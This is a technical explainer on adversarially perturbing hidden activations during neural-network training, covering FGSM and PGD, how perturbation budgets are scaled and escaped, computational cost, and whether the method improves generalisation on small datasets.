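# Adversarial perturbation of hidden activations during training, and generalisation from scarce data

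## Perturbing inputs and perturbing hidden activations

Adversarial perturbation of hidden activations is a method of training neural networks. At each training step, an automatic procedure called the adversary shifts some of the values the network computes internally by a limited amount, in the direction that most increases the network's error. The network then trains on the shifted values. The method is a variant of adversarial training, which shifts the network's inputs in the same way. Most work on adversarial training aims at security, so that a network still answers correctly when someone tampers with its input. Since 2013, researchers have also used the internal variant to try to improve accuracy on ordinary data the network has not seen before. They disagree on whether it does, which matters most where training data is scarce and accuracy on new data is hardest to achieve.

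### Layers, loss and overfitting

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs the resulting list. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds a score for each class. The lists in between are the hidden activations. A network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, might take in 784 pixel values, compute successive hidden activations of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and output ten scores. Below, h denotes the hidden activation that one chosen layer outputs for a given input, and each number in h belongs to one unit of that layer.

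Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's prediction is from the correct label. For each weight, the gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. The computation of these gradients runs backwards from the output and also produces the gradient of the loss with respect to every hidden activation and input value. An adversary uses these additional gradients to change the activations or the input so that the loss rises, while keeping the weights fixed.

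Low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good predictions on new data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Dropout* that a large network trained on limited data learns many relationships that hold in the training set by chance and fail in new data from the same source. This is called overfitting, and the difference between performance on training data and on unseen data is the generalisation gap. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) describe a small MNIST network that misclassified none of its training digits and 1.64% of the test digits, a gap of 1.64 percentage points. A regulariser is a technique that narrows the gap by making training harder or more constrained.

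### Perturbing the input

Szegedy and colleagues also found that they could make networks misclassify nearly any image by computing a change too small for a person to see. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation equal to the full range of pixel values made MNIST digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Computed distortions roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

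Input-space adversarial training puts such altered inputs into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its label, θ the weights, L the loss, and δ the perturbation. The budget ε is the largest size allowed for δ, measured in some norm, often the largest change to any single pixel. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted δ that most increases the loss on each example, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations.

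Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practice relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a small δ the loss changes by approximately the gradient multiplied entry by entry with δ and summed. If no entry may exceed ε, that sum is largest when every entry moves by the full ε in the sign of its own gradient:

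$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The reason the FGSM step does so much more damage than noise is easiest to see in a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of typical magnitude m. FGSM changes each input by ε in the direction that pushes the output the same way, so the output moves by εmn. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by only about εm√n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the FGSM movement is about 28 times as large.

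Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and returns the result to the permitted region whenever it has strayed outside (the operation written Π):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, though rare points with higher loss could still exist.

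Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test data, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test data that an attacker has altered. Goodfellow and colleagues improved both on MNIST. Adversarial training cut the clean error of a large network from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%, and error on FGSM-altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In image recognition, however, input-space adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. A gain in robust accuracy is therefore not evidence of better generalisation to unaltered data.

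### Perturbing a hidden activation

The hidden version needs one more piece of notation. Cut the network at a layer, and let g be the lower part, which turns the input x into the hidden activation h = g(x), and f the upper part, which turns h into a prediction. The whole network is then f(g(x)). The adversary now adds its perturbation at the cut:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(g(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

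FGSM and PGD can also be applied to hidden activations, with h in place of x. In the simplest version, a training step computes h, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to h, uses it to set δ, runs the upper part of the network on h + δ, and updates the weights of both parts to lower the resulting loss. After training, the network runs normally, without the perturbation. Some methods perturb several layers at once.

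The two objectives differ mathematically only in where δ enters. A person can look at an altered image and confirm that it still shows a cat, which justifies training the network to keep answering "cat". However, no one can inspect an altered activation this way, and Casper and colleagues point out that it may not correspond to any possible input.

Input budgets also have a natural scale. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. For MNIST they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits. Hidden activations have no comparable scale, because one unit's usual range may be many times another's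 and training can change all of these ranges.

Perturbing hidden activations directly tests only f, because the perturbation is added to the output of g. If a tiny change η to an image makes g(x + η) − g(x) larger than ε, training against hidden perturbations of size ε gives no guarantee about that image. The lower part still learns from this training, since the gradient of the loss at h + δ passes back through g. It can, for instance, learn to move the activations of different classes further apart.

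### Changes to activations without an adversary

Researchers perturbed hidden activations at random before they did so adversarially. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, which switches off a random selection of units, commonly half, each time the network sees a training example. No unit can then rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. At test time all units stay on, with their outgoing weights scaled down to compensate. Srivastava and colleagues found that multiplying each activation by Gaussian noise instead worked about as well, with 0.95% error against dropout's 1.08% on MNIST and 12.5% against 12.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

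*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) blends the hidden activations of two training examples and their labels in the same proportion. If a cat contributes 70% of the activation and a truck 30%, the network should output 70% cat and 30% truck. In *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, Li (2026) writes dropout, Manifold Mixup and the adversarial method in the common form h + δ, where h is the hidden activation and δ is the change made to it. Gaussian noise also fits this form.

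| Method | Perturbation δ | What sets its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −h in the units switched off, 0 elsewhere | chance |
| Multiplicative Gaussian noise | each entry of h times a random number with mean zero | chance |
| Manifold Mixup | λ(h′ − h), with h′ from another example and λ random between 0 and 1 | the other example |
| Adversarial perturbation | the δ within budget that raises the loss most | the gradient of the loss |

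Methods that perturb hidden activations without an adversary, such as dropout and Manifold Mixup, can improve clean accuracy, so they are the important controls for adversarial methods. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues measured a test error of 4.96% without a regulariser, 5.09% with dropout and 3.77% with Manifold Mixup. An adversarial method that beats plain training may therefore do so only because it perturbs the activations. An experiment has to show that perturbing them in the adversarial direction helps more than perturbing them in a random one before the gain can be attributed to the adversary.

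Training on adversarial perturbations might improve generalisation more than training on random noise. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) argues that noise pushes the network to widen the margin around each example in every direction, while an adversarial step heads roughly for the nearest decision boundary, where the margin is thinnest. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) perturbed the layers of an already trained network and plotted the activations of two classes. The classes stayed cleanly separable under random perturbations but mixed under adversarial ones of the same nominal intensity. This shows that the adversarial direction disturbs the network more, but not that training on it generalises better. It also exposes a problem with using random noise of equal size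 as the control, as is usual. Such noise may disturb the network far less, as the factor of 28 above suggests, so a fair comparison would tune its strength separately.

Much of the benefit of Manifold Mixup evidently comes from letting the lower part, g, adapt. When Verma and colleagues blocked the gradient from reaching the layers below the blend, the error on CIFAR-10 was 4.33%, against 2.95% for the full method and 4.83% for plain training. The same may not hold for adversarial perturbations, but it would be odd to assume that only f matters.

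The effect of the controls also depends on the amount of data. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues saw no gain from dropout with 100 or 500 training images; the gain then rose with more data and later declined. Their explanation is that a big enough network can memorise a tiny training set despite the noise. Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, got a different result with much smaller networks and dropout in the last layer only. With ten CIFAR-10 images per class, also 100 in all, dropout raised the accuracy of their smallest network from 27.1% to 29.7%. With 40 images per class of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised the accuracy of a medium-sized network from 53.4% to 64.1%. They reported the best test accuracy reached during each run, which inflates every figure, though presumably with and without dropout alike. So a curve showing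 that an adversarial method helps at some data size means little without the control's curve for comparison.

Ordinary training serves as a control, and tuning it poorly makes other methods look better than they are. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) tuned ordinary training and ten specialised methods with equal care, then compared them on five small datasets, most with 500 to 600 training images. Tuning improved ordinary training by about 13 percentage points, and only one of the ten methods then clearly beat it. Their survey of the field included a method that adversarially perturbs hidden features, but they didn't test it because its developers had released no code.

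### What "scarce data" can mean

Papers use the phrase for at least four situations, which differ mainly in what else the network has had to learn from.

- Few training examples in all. The network learns from tens or hundreds of examples per class and nothing else, so the lower and upper parts both depend on the small set.
- Few examples of some classes. The rare classes may be as small as those in a small dataset, but the common ones supply plenty of material from which to learn general features.
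- Few labels for new classes. In few-shot recognition the network first trains on a large labelled set of other categories and then has to tell new ones apart from perhaps one or five examples each.
- A small fine-tuning set. A large network has already trained on a great deal of data, and a small set adapts it to a particular task.

Brigato and colleagues keep these settings apart, and the separation matters more than usual for hidden perturbations because the adversary perturbs activations computed by g. Directions in that activation space may correspond to meaningful variation if g was trained on abundant earlier data, but they may reflect little more than the accidents of the sample if g was trained on only 500 images. Success in few-shot recognition or fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about training from scratch on a small set.

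The earliest results on hidden perturbation conflict. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on adversarial examples to below 1.2% test error, against 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. They got the improvement only when they generated perturbations for the outputs of each layer, and those at the higher layers seemed the most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues, using FGSM on networks whose activations have no upper limit, usually did better by perturbing the input alone. Neither paper varied the number of training examples. It remains unclear whether perturbing a hidden layer in an adversarially chosen direction improves clean accuracy beyond what random disturbance and careful tuning achieve, and whether the improvement appears, grows or vanishes as data becomes scarce in each of these four senses.

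## How a hidden perturbation is computed and scaled

The gradient of the loss determines the direction of a hidden perturbation. Its size is harder to set because hidden activations have no fixed scale. A perturbation of a given size may disturb the network strongly early in training but have almost no effect later, and its effect can also differ greatly between layers.

### One training step

In the pseudocode below, g is again the lower part of the network and f the upper part, and the adversary takes K gradient steps of length α.

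```
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    h = g(x)                               # lower part, one pass
    δ = 0
    repeat K times:
        a = gradient of L(f(h + δ), y) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α · a / ‖a‖                # move uphill
        if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ = ε · δ / ‖δ‖       # return to the budget
    loss = L(f(h + δ), y)                  # another pass, upper part only
    update the weights of f and g to lower the loss, holding δ constant
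```

Every example in the batch gets its own δ. The pseudocode measures δ by its L2 norm, or Euclidean length. Under the same linear approximation as in FGSM, the most damaging δ of a given length points along a, so with K = 1 and α = ε the result is δ = εa/‖a‖. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied this step to word embeddings, the vectors a text network looks up for each word.

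Suppose the upper part is a single linear unit that computes the score w·h, with w = (1, −1), h = (2, 1) and correct label +1. The score is 1, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is (−0.269, 0.269). With ε = 0.5, the perturbation δ is (−0.354, 0.354), which moves h to (1.646, 1.354), lowers the score to 0.293 and raises the loss to 0.557. Because the upper part is linear, this δ is the exact worst case. With several nonlinear layers above h, one gradient step only approximates the worst case.

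The weight update then uses the shifted activation, so it moves w in the direction (1.646, 1.354) instead of (2, 1). The lower part of the network receives a gradient with respect to h that has the same direction as in ordinary training but is about 1.6 times as large.

The update holds δ constant, which is a simplification because the worst δ changes with the weights. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient taken with δ fixed still lowers the worst-case loss if δ is the true maximiser and the objective is smooth enough. The theorem does not cover an approximate δ. Goodfellow and colleagues tried input perturbations for which the gradient also accounted for how the perturbation changes with the weights, and found a much weaker regularising effect.

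Many methods train on a weighted sum of the clean and perturbed losses. Li computes one δ for a whole class, and some few-shot methods shift only the style statistics of an image. *Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) uses PGD with five steps of size 1 and a budget of 0.3 per entry. Each step overshoots the budget and clipping returns every entry to +0.3 or −0.3, so later steps can change only the signs.

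### What the step costs

If one forward pass through the whole network is one unit of computation, a backward pass takes about two units, one for the gradients of the activations and one for those of the weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about three. The upper part of the network, f, accounts for a share q of the computation. Each adversary step runs f forward and then backward for its activations only, which takes 2q units. The rest of the training step takes as much computation as ordinary training, because the lower part runs forward only once. With K adversary steps, the total is about 3 + 2Kq units. The extra computation is proportional to q, so it falls as the chosen layer gets deeper.

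| Share of computation above the perturbed layer | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (input perturbation) | +67% | +200% | +533% |
| Half | +33% | +100% | +267% |
| One-tenth | +7% | +20% | +53% |

Li found that three perturbation steps at a deep layer of a 110-layer image network added about 18% to training time, and that perturbing several layers took about 2.5 times as long as perturbing one. The 18% may be low for other hardware or code, because Li puts a full extra forward and backward pass at about 30%, whereas counting operations gives 100%.

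Language-model safety researchers call training under adversarial hidden perturbations latent adversarial training (LAT). He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They therefore compute δ on a pruned copy of the model, which lacks a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and apply it to the full model. This saves about 20% of the computation per step, but the resulting δ approximates the worst case for the copy rather than for the model being trained.

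### How training can escape a fixed budget

Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights and biases feeding such a layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the layer's activations are now ten times larger, so a perturbation of fixed length added to them is ten times smaller relative to them.

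In the example, h becomes (20, 10) and w becomes (0.1, −0.1). The score is still 1 and the clean loss is still 0.313. The same budget of 0.5 now lowers the score only to 0.929, and the perturbed loss is 0.333 instead of 0.557. The perturbation therefore raises the loss by less than a tenth as much as before, even though the network has learned nothing.

An L2 adversary with budget ε lowers a linear unit's score, w·h, by ε‖w‖, so gradient descent on the perturbed loss favours a small w and an h large enough to preserve w·h. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the corresponding term for FGSM, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. They noted that, unlike a weight penalty, this term is inside the loss, so it fades once the network predicts with enough confidence.

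Goodfellow and colleagues reported that networks with unbounded hidden units responded to hidden perturbations by making their activations very large, and they blamed this for their poor results. They gave no measurements of the growth. Miyato and colleagues expected the same problem with word embeddings and prevented it before running their experiments.

### Ways to fix the scale

Setting the budget as a percentage of the length of h closes the loophole. In the example, h has length 2.236, so a budget of 0.5 is about 22.4% of it. After the tenfold rescaling, h has length 22.36, and the same percentage allows a shift of 5. This lowers the score by 5 × 0.141 = 0.707, again to 0.293, and the perturbed loss is again 0.557. Any other rescaling factor cancels in the same way.

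The weight update must also account for the shift's dependence on ‖h‖. If the update treats the absolute shift as constant, its gradient still pushes towards a larger h and a smaller w, although the adversary cancels the gain at the next step by making a larger shift. Writing the shift as ‖h‖ times a relative perturbation, and holding only the relative perturbation constant, fixes this by letting the gradient pass through ‖h‖.

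A relative budget also has a weakness, because length is a crude measure of scale and an offset that carries no information can make the adversary far stronger. Adding 10 to both entries of h in the example gives (12, 11). The score is still 1, because the common offset cancels in the product with w, but the length of h is now 16.3. The budget therefore grows to 3.6, and the perturbation lowers the score to about −4.1.

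Normalising activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation fixes both their scale and their offset. Miyato and colleagues did this to word embeddings, weighting each word by its frequency when computing the mean and standard deviation. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, standardises each unit over the current batch but usually then multiplies the result by a learned gain. Unless something limits that gain, training can still weaken the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by raising the gain and shrinking the next layer's weights.

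A perturbation added before batch normalisation is easier to escape by enlarging h, because the normalisation undoes the enlargement and the next weights don't have to shrink.

An adversary can rotate h by a small angle instead of adding a vector to it, so the length of h doesn't matter. In the example, rotating h 10 degrees towards the decision boundary lowers the score to 0.464 both before and after rescaling. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way, but it regularised much less than perturbing the input, so fixing the scale is not enough to make hidden perturbation useful.

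A sigmoid unit saturates at 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.1 always covers a tenth of its possible range. Training can spread the activations over more of that range, but not beyond it. This limit may partly explain the early disagreement, since Szegedy and colleagues got their favourable result with sigmoid units.

Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, discourages extreme rescaling, but moderate rescaling can still weaken the perturbation. If the weights into and out of a layer start with equal squared size, a tenfold rescaling multiplies their combined penalty by about 50. A rescaling of 1.5 raises the penalty by only 35% and still removes a third of the perturbation's effect on the score.

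Perturbation budgets can be measured once and then fixed if the part of the network that produces the features is not trained, because training then cannot enlarge the features relative to the budgets. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes such a case, in which a small classifier is fine-tuned on stored representations of text. The features form two blocks, and the budget for each entry is 25% of its block's mean absolute value.

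### The same budget at different layers

The same ε can have very different effects at different points in a network. Slim and colleagues tested a network that compresses sentences, sends them over a noisy channel and reconstructs them. They perturbed it at three points, each time with ε = 0.3 per entry, and scored the reconstructions by word overlap, where 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.71 when they perturbed the word embeddings, 0.10 when they perturbed the output of the encoder that follows, and 0.96 when they perturbed the compressed version, which has 16 numbers per word.

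They could predict this ranking from unperturbed inputs. For a budget per entry, the largest rise in loss, to a first approximation, is

$$s = \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_h L\rVert_1,$$

that is, ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The encoder output had the largest s and the compressed layer the smallest. A match among only three points is weak evidence for the formula, since it would arise by chance one time in six, but the gap between 0.10 and 0.96 leaves little doubt that layers need separate budgets.

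A layer's depth alone is a poor guide to its perturbation budget. Li gives shallower layers smaller budgets, multiplying by a default factor of 0.7 for each layer further from the output, because later layers can amplify an early disturbance. This reasoning relies on an upper bound on amplification, which a real perturbation may not reach. In Slim and colleagues' network, the middle point was the most fragile, but Li's rule would have given the smallest budget to the earliest point.

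Language-model researchers still use absolute budgets. The LAT run in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a single L2 limit of 6.0 for the embeddings and three later layers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports tuning the L2 radius on one model and reusing it unchanged on other model families. On the model used for tuning, attacks succeeded less often as the radius grew, but increasing it beyond 1 helped little, so the exact value may not matter much for that model. Activations are probably also less likely to outgrow a fixed budget in short fine-tuning runs (500 steps in the first paper) than in training from scratch, where they have far longer to grow.

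### Reusing the previous batch's gradients

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues avoid the adversary's extra passes altogether. Their algorithm perturbs many layers at once:

1. Train on the first batch normally. At each chosen layer, store the sign of every entry of the loss gradient.
2. On the next batch, add ε times the stored signs to that layer's activations.
3. Compute the loss, run the usual backward pass and update the weights. Replace the stored signs with those from this pass.
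4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new batch, and remove the perturbation at test time.

The backward pass has to compute these gradients anyway, so the method needs only some extra memory and a few additions. However, the perturbation is not the worst case for the example it is applied to. The fifth image in a batch, for example, receives signs computed for the fifth image in the previous batch, with weights that are one update out of date.

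Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that this still works because successive images usually belong to different classes, so the borrowed gradient pushes the activation towards a wrong class. In the linear example, it does the opposite. Suppose the previous example had the same h but the label −1. Raising its loss means raising the score, so its stored signs are (+, −). Adding 0.354 times these signs to the current h raises the score to 1.707 and lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.167. The borrowed gradient lowers the current example's loss because the labels differ, and would have raised it if they had matched. With more classes and nonlinear layers, the loss could move either way, so the effect has to be measured.

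On a small network trained normally on CIFAR-10, perturbing all layers with gradients borrowed from other images cut test accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7% at ε = 0.1, while an ordinary FGSM perturbation of the input cut it to 41.6%. Borrowed gradients at the input alone had a negligible effect, so the hidden-layer perturbations are clearly damaging in combination. But the comparison is between perturbing many layers and perturbing one, so it does not show how the damage from borrowed gradients compares with the damage each image's own gradients would do at the same layers.

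The algorithm multiplies ε by the range of the gradients at each layer. When h grows tenfold and the next weights shrink tenfold, the gradient with respect to h also shrinks tenfold, so the perturbation becomes a hundred times smaller relative to h. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 would shrink to 0.05, and the perturbed loss would be 0.315, barely above the clean loss. Multiplying ε by the size of the gradient therefore makes it easier for the network to weaken the perturbation by rescaling, whereas dividing by it would cancel the effect of the rescaling. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues place the perturbation after batch normalisation in networks that have it, which leaves the learned gain as the main means of rescaling h.

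The rule also shrinks the perturbation as the network fits its training set and the gradients get smaller. On a very small training set this could happen early, when a regulariser is most needed, though they did not test it.

### Perturbing every layer at once

Wei and Ma start from a theoretical quantity, the all-layer margin. It is the smallest combined perturbation of all layers that makes the network misclassify an example, with each layer's perturbation measured relative to the size of its activations. Their algorithm, all-layer margin optimisation (AMO), trains the network to enlarge this margin. In place of a hard budget, the adversary pays a penalty for size:

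$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x,\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here F(x, δ) is the output of the network when every chosen layer replaces its activation h with h + ‖h‖δ, using its own part of δ. For each batch, AMO proceeds as follows:

1. Set δ to zero for every example and every layer.
2. Run the network, compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to its δ, shrink δ slightly to account for the penalty, and add a small multiple of the gradient. Repeat t times.
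3. Run the network with the final δ, and update the weights to lower the perturbed loss, with weight decay as usual.

Because of the factor ‖h‖, the rescaling does not change the effect of AMO's perturbation. With the published step size of 0.01, the perturbation lowers the score in the linear example by 0.027 whether h is (2, 1) or (20, 10). The gradient for the weight update also passes through ‖h‖, so the perturbation does not push the update to enlarge h.

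AMO approximates the worst-case perturbation for each example, using that example's own gradient at all layers jointly. In their clean-accuracy experiments, Wei and Ma used t = 1 and found that a larger t made little difference. With t = 1 there is only a single step from zero, so the penalty λ has nothing to shrink and the step size is the only setting that controls the perturbation's strength. The result equals the exact worst case only if the loss is linear in δ and λ is 50. As in gradient reuse, the perturbation weakens when an example's gradient becomes small.

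One step over the whole network takes five units of computation, about 67% more than the three units of ordinary training. Reusing gradients adds almost no computation, but the perturbation is then no longer specific to the example.

### Learning the strength of random noise

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, keep the direction random and learn only the strength. After each convolution, their method adds Gaussian noise with a separate standard deviation θ for every entry of the layer's output. After 20 epochs (passes through the training set) without noise, training alternates between two updates:

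1. Hold θ fixed and update the network's weights to lower the loss under the noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update θ to lower the loss plus a term that rewards larger noise, −γ√θ/τ. Reset any θ below a minimum to that minimum.

The constant γ sets the strength of the reward, which gradually weakens as τ grows from epoch to epoch. Without the reward, the noise would die out, because both updates lower the loss and removing the noise is the easiest way to do that. Jeddi and colleagues point to an earlier method with learned noise in which the noise strengths did drift towards zero.

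These perturbations have a random direction, and the loss gradient reduces θ most where noise does most harm. The noise therefore tends to end up largest where the network tolerates it best, whereas an adversary would make it largest where it does most harm, so the perturbations are not the worst case for any example. This reading fits a comparison by Jeddi and colleagues, in which clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points lower on the three networks they tested when only the reward set θ.

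The scale problem also remains, because θ is not tied to the size of h. Residual networks, which they used, usually apply batch normalisation after the convolution, so larger convolution weights would make the noise negligible relative to h without changing the predictions.

Learn2Perturb also differs in purpose. It keeps the noise on at test time to make attacks harder, and trains on PGD-altered inputs as well. Across the three networks, it raised accuracy under PGD attack from 39–44% with input-space adversarial training alone to 51–56%. Its accuracy on unaltered data was 83.6–85.3%, slightly below input-space training on each network and 8 to 10 points below ordinary training, so these results don't support using it as a regulariser for such data.

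## What invariance is learned, and why it could reduce the data needed

Training against perturbations of the hidden activations h makes the loss less sensitive to changes in h. This could reduce the data needed, because a network that is insensitive to some kind of variation does not need training examples of every version of it. It helps only if those changes in h correspond to changes in the input that are irrelevant to the task.

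### A penalty on the gradient

Under the same linear approximation as in FGSM, choosing the worst δ within the budget gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(h+\delta)\;\approx\;L(h)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_h L\rVert_*$$

The last factor is the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest dot product between the gradient and a perturbation of size 1. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If it limits the size of each entry of δ, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the formula Slim and colleagues used to compare layers. To first order, then, adversarial training adds a penalty on the slope of the loss around each training activation.

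Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived this result for inputs in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and the same algebra applies to h. They point out that the Euclidean case matches double backpropagation, a penalty Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation, not security.

In the running example, with w = (1, −1), h = (2, 1) and label +1, the gradient has length 0.380. A budget of 0.5 should therefore raise the loss by 0.190, while the true rise is 0.244. With a budget of 0.05 the estimate is 0.0190 and the true rise 0.0195. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, proved an upper limit for perturbations just before a linear last layer:

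$$L(h+\delta)-L(h)\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_h L\rVert+\frac{D^2}{8}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the example the limit is 0.253, close to the actual value. It can be much looser in real networks. Opazo shifted the last hidden activations of five CIFAR-10 networks along the gradient. When the shift was 1% of the activation's length, the limit was typically 38 times the actual rise. At 0.001%, it was only 4% too high.

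Random noise penalises the curvature of the loss rather than its gradient, because the noise's first-order effects cancel on average. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) contrasts the gradient penalty with Gaussian noise, which amounts to a penalty on the trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature. In the example, noise with a typical length of 0.5 raises the average loss by about 0.025, a tenth of the increase caused by an adversary with the same budget.

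A network can lower the slope without learning anything useful, by rescaling its layers or becoming more confident on the training examples. Low sensitivity to hidden perturbations is therefore weak evidence of a better representation. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) measures the smallest change in one neuron's output that flips the prediction, and considers training the network to make that change as large as possible. With that objective, the network tended to inflate its output scores or shrink its weights to extremely small values, so Suri and Evans switched to a different penalty.

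### From hidden activations back to inputs

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_h L,$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the lower part, g. Flattening the upper part makes the second factor small, but J can still be large. Opazo accordingly converts a safe radius around h into a safe radius around x by dividing it by an upper limit on how much g stretches distances. Someone has to establish that limit separately.

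A lower part with two inputs shows what this does to the geometry. Suppose g multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1:

$$h = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}x$$

An input change (η₁, η₂) moves h by (10η₁, 0.1η₂). The hidden perturbations of length at most ε therefore correspond to the input changes with

$$(10\,\eta_1)^2+(0.1\,\eta_2)^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

This is an ellipse with half-axes ε/10 and 10ε. With ε = 0.5, training covers changes of up to 0.05 in the first input and 5 in the second.

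Now suppose the upper part computes the score h₁ + h₂ for an example with label +1. The worst hidden perturbation is (−0.354, −0.354), which lowers the score by 0.707 and corresponds to changing the first input by −0.035 and the second by −3.54. The worst input perturbation of the same size, 0.5, would change almost only the first input and lower the score by 5. So hidden perturbation mostly trains the network against large changes in the input that g compresses, and does little to protect it against small changes in the input that g amplifies.

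In a deep network, J differs from one input to the next and the ellipse is accurate only for small perturbations, but its long axes are still the directions g has learned to compress. If the second input is the brightness of a photograph and brightness is irrelevant to the class, the training extends the network's tolerance to brightness levels absent from the training set. This is the most direct way hidden perturbation could replace data.

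The same mechanism can suppress a useful feature. Suppose the second input varies between −1 and 1 and helps to distinguish the classes, but g has not yet learned to amplify it. Its whole range in h is then −0.1 to 0.1, which a perturbation of 0.5 easily exceeds. Unless g learns to amplify this feature, the upper part does better under attack by relying on others. The gradient passing back through g pushes it to amplify features that predict the training labels, but on a small training set some of these do so only by chance.

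### Whether hidden directions are meaningful

One argument for perturbing hidden activations is that directions in a deep layer are more semantic than directions in pixel space, so moving along a deep-layer direction might change an animal's pose instead of adding speckle. Li conjectures that perturbing an early layer works like ordinary image augmentation, while perturbing a deep layer changes the relations between classes.

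Interpretability results give only limited support to the idea that adding a vector to one image's hidden activation can produce the activation of another plausible image. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) cites Szegedy and colleagues' finding that an arbitrary direction in a hidden layer can be as interpretable as a single unit. But images along a direction can share a recognisable feature even if adding a vector in that direction does not have this effect.

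Often no image would produce the perturbed h. When a 1,024-unit layer follows a 784-pixel input, as in the MNIST network described earlier, small pixel changes can move h in at most 784 independent directions, which leaves at least 240 that they cannot reach. Real digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 free pixels do, so most hidden perturbations probably have a large component that corresponds to no digit.

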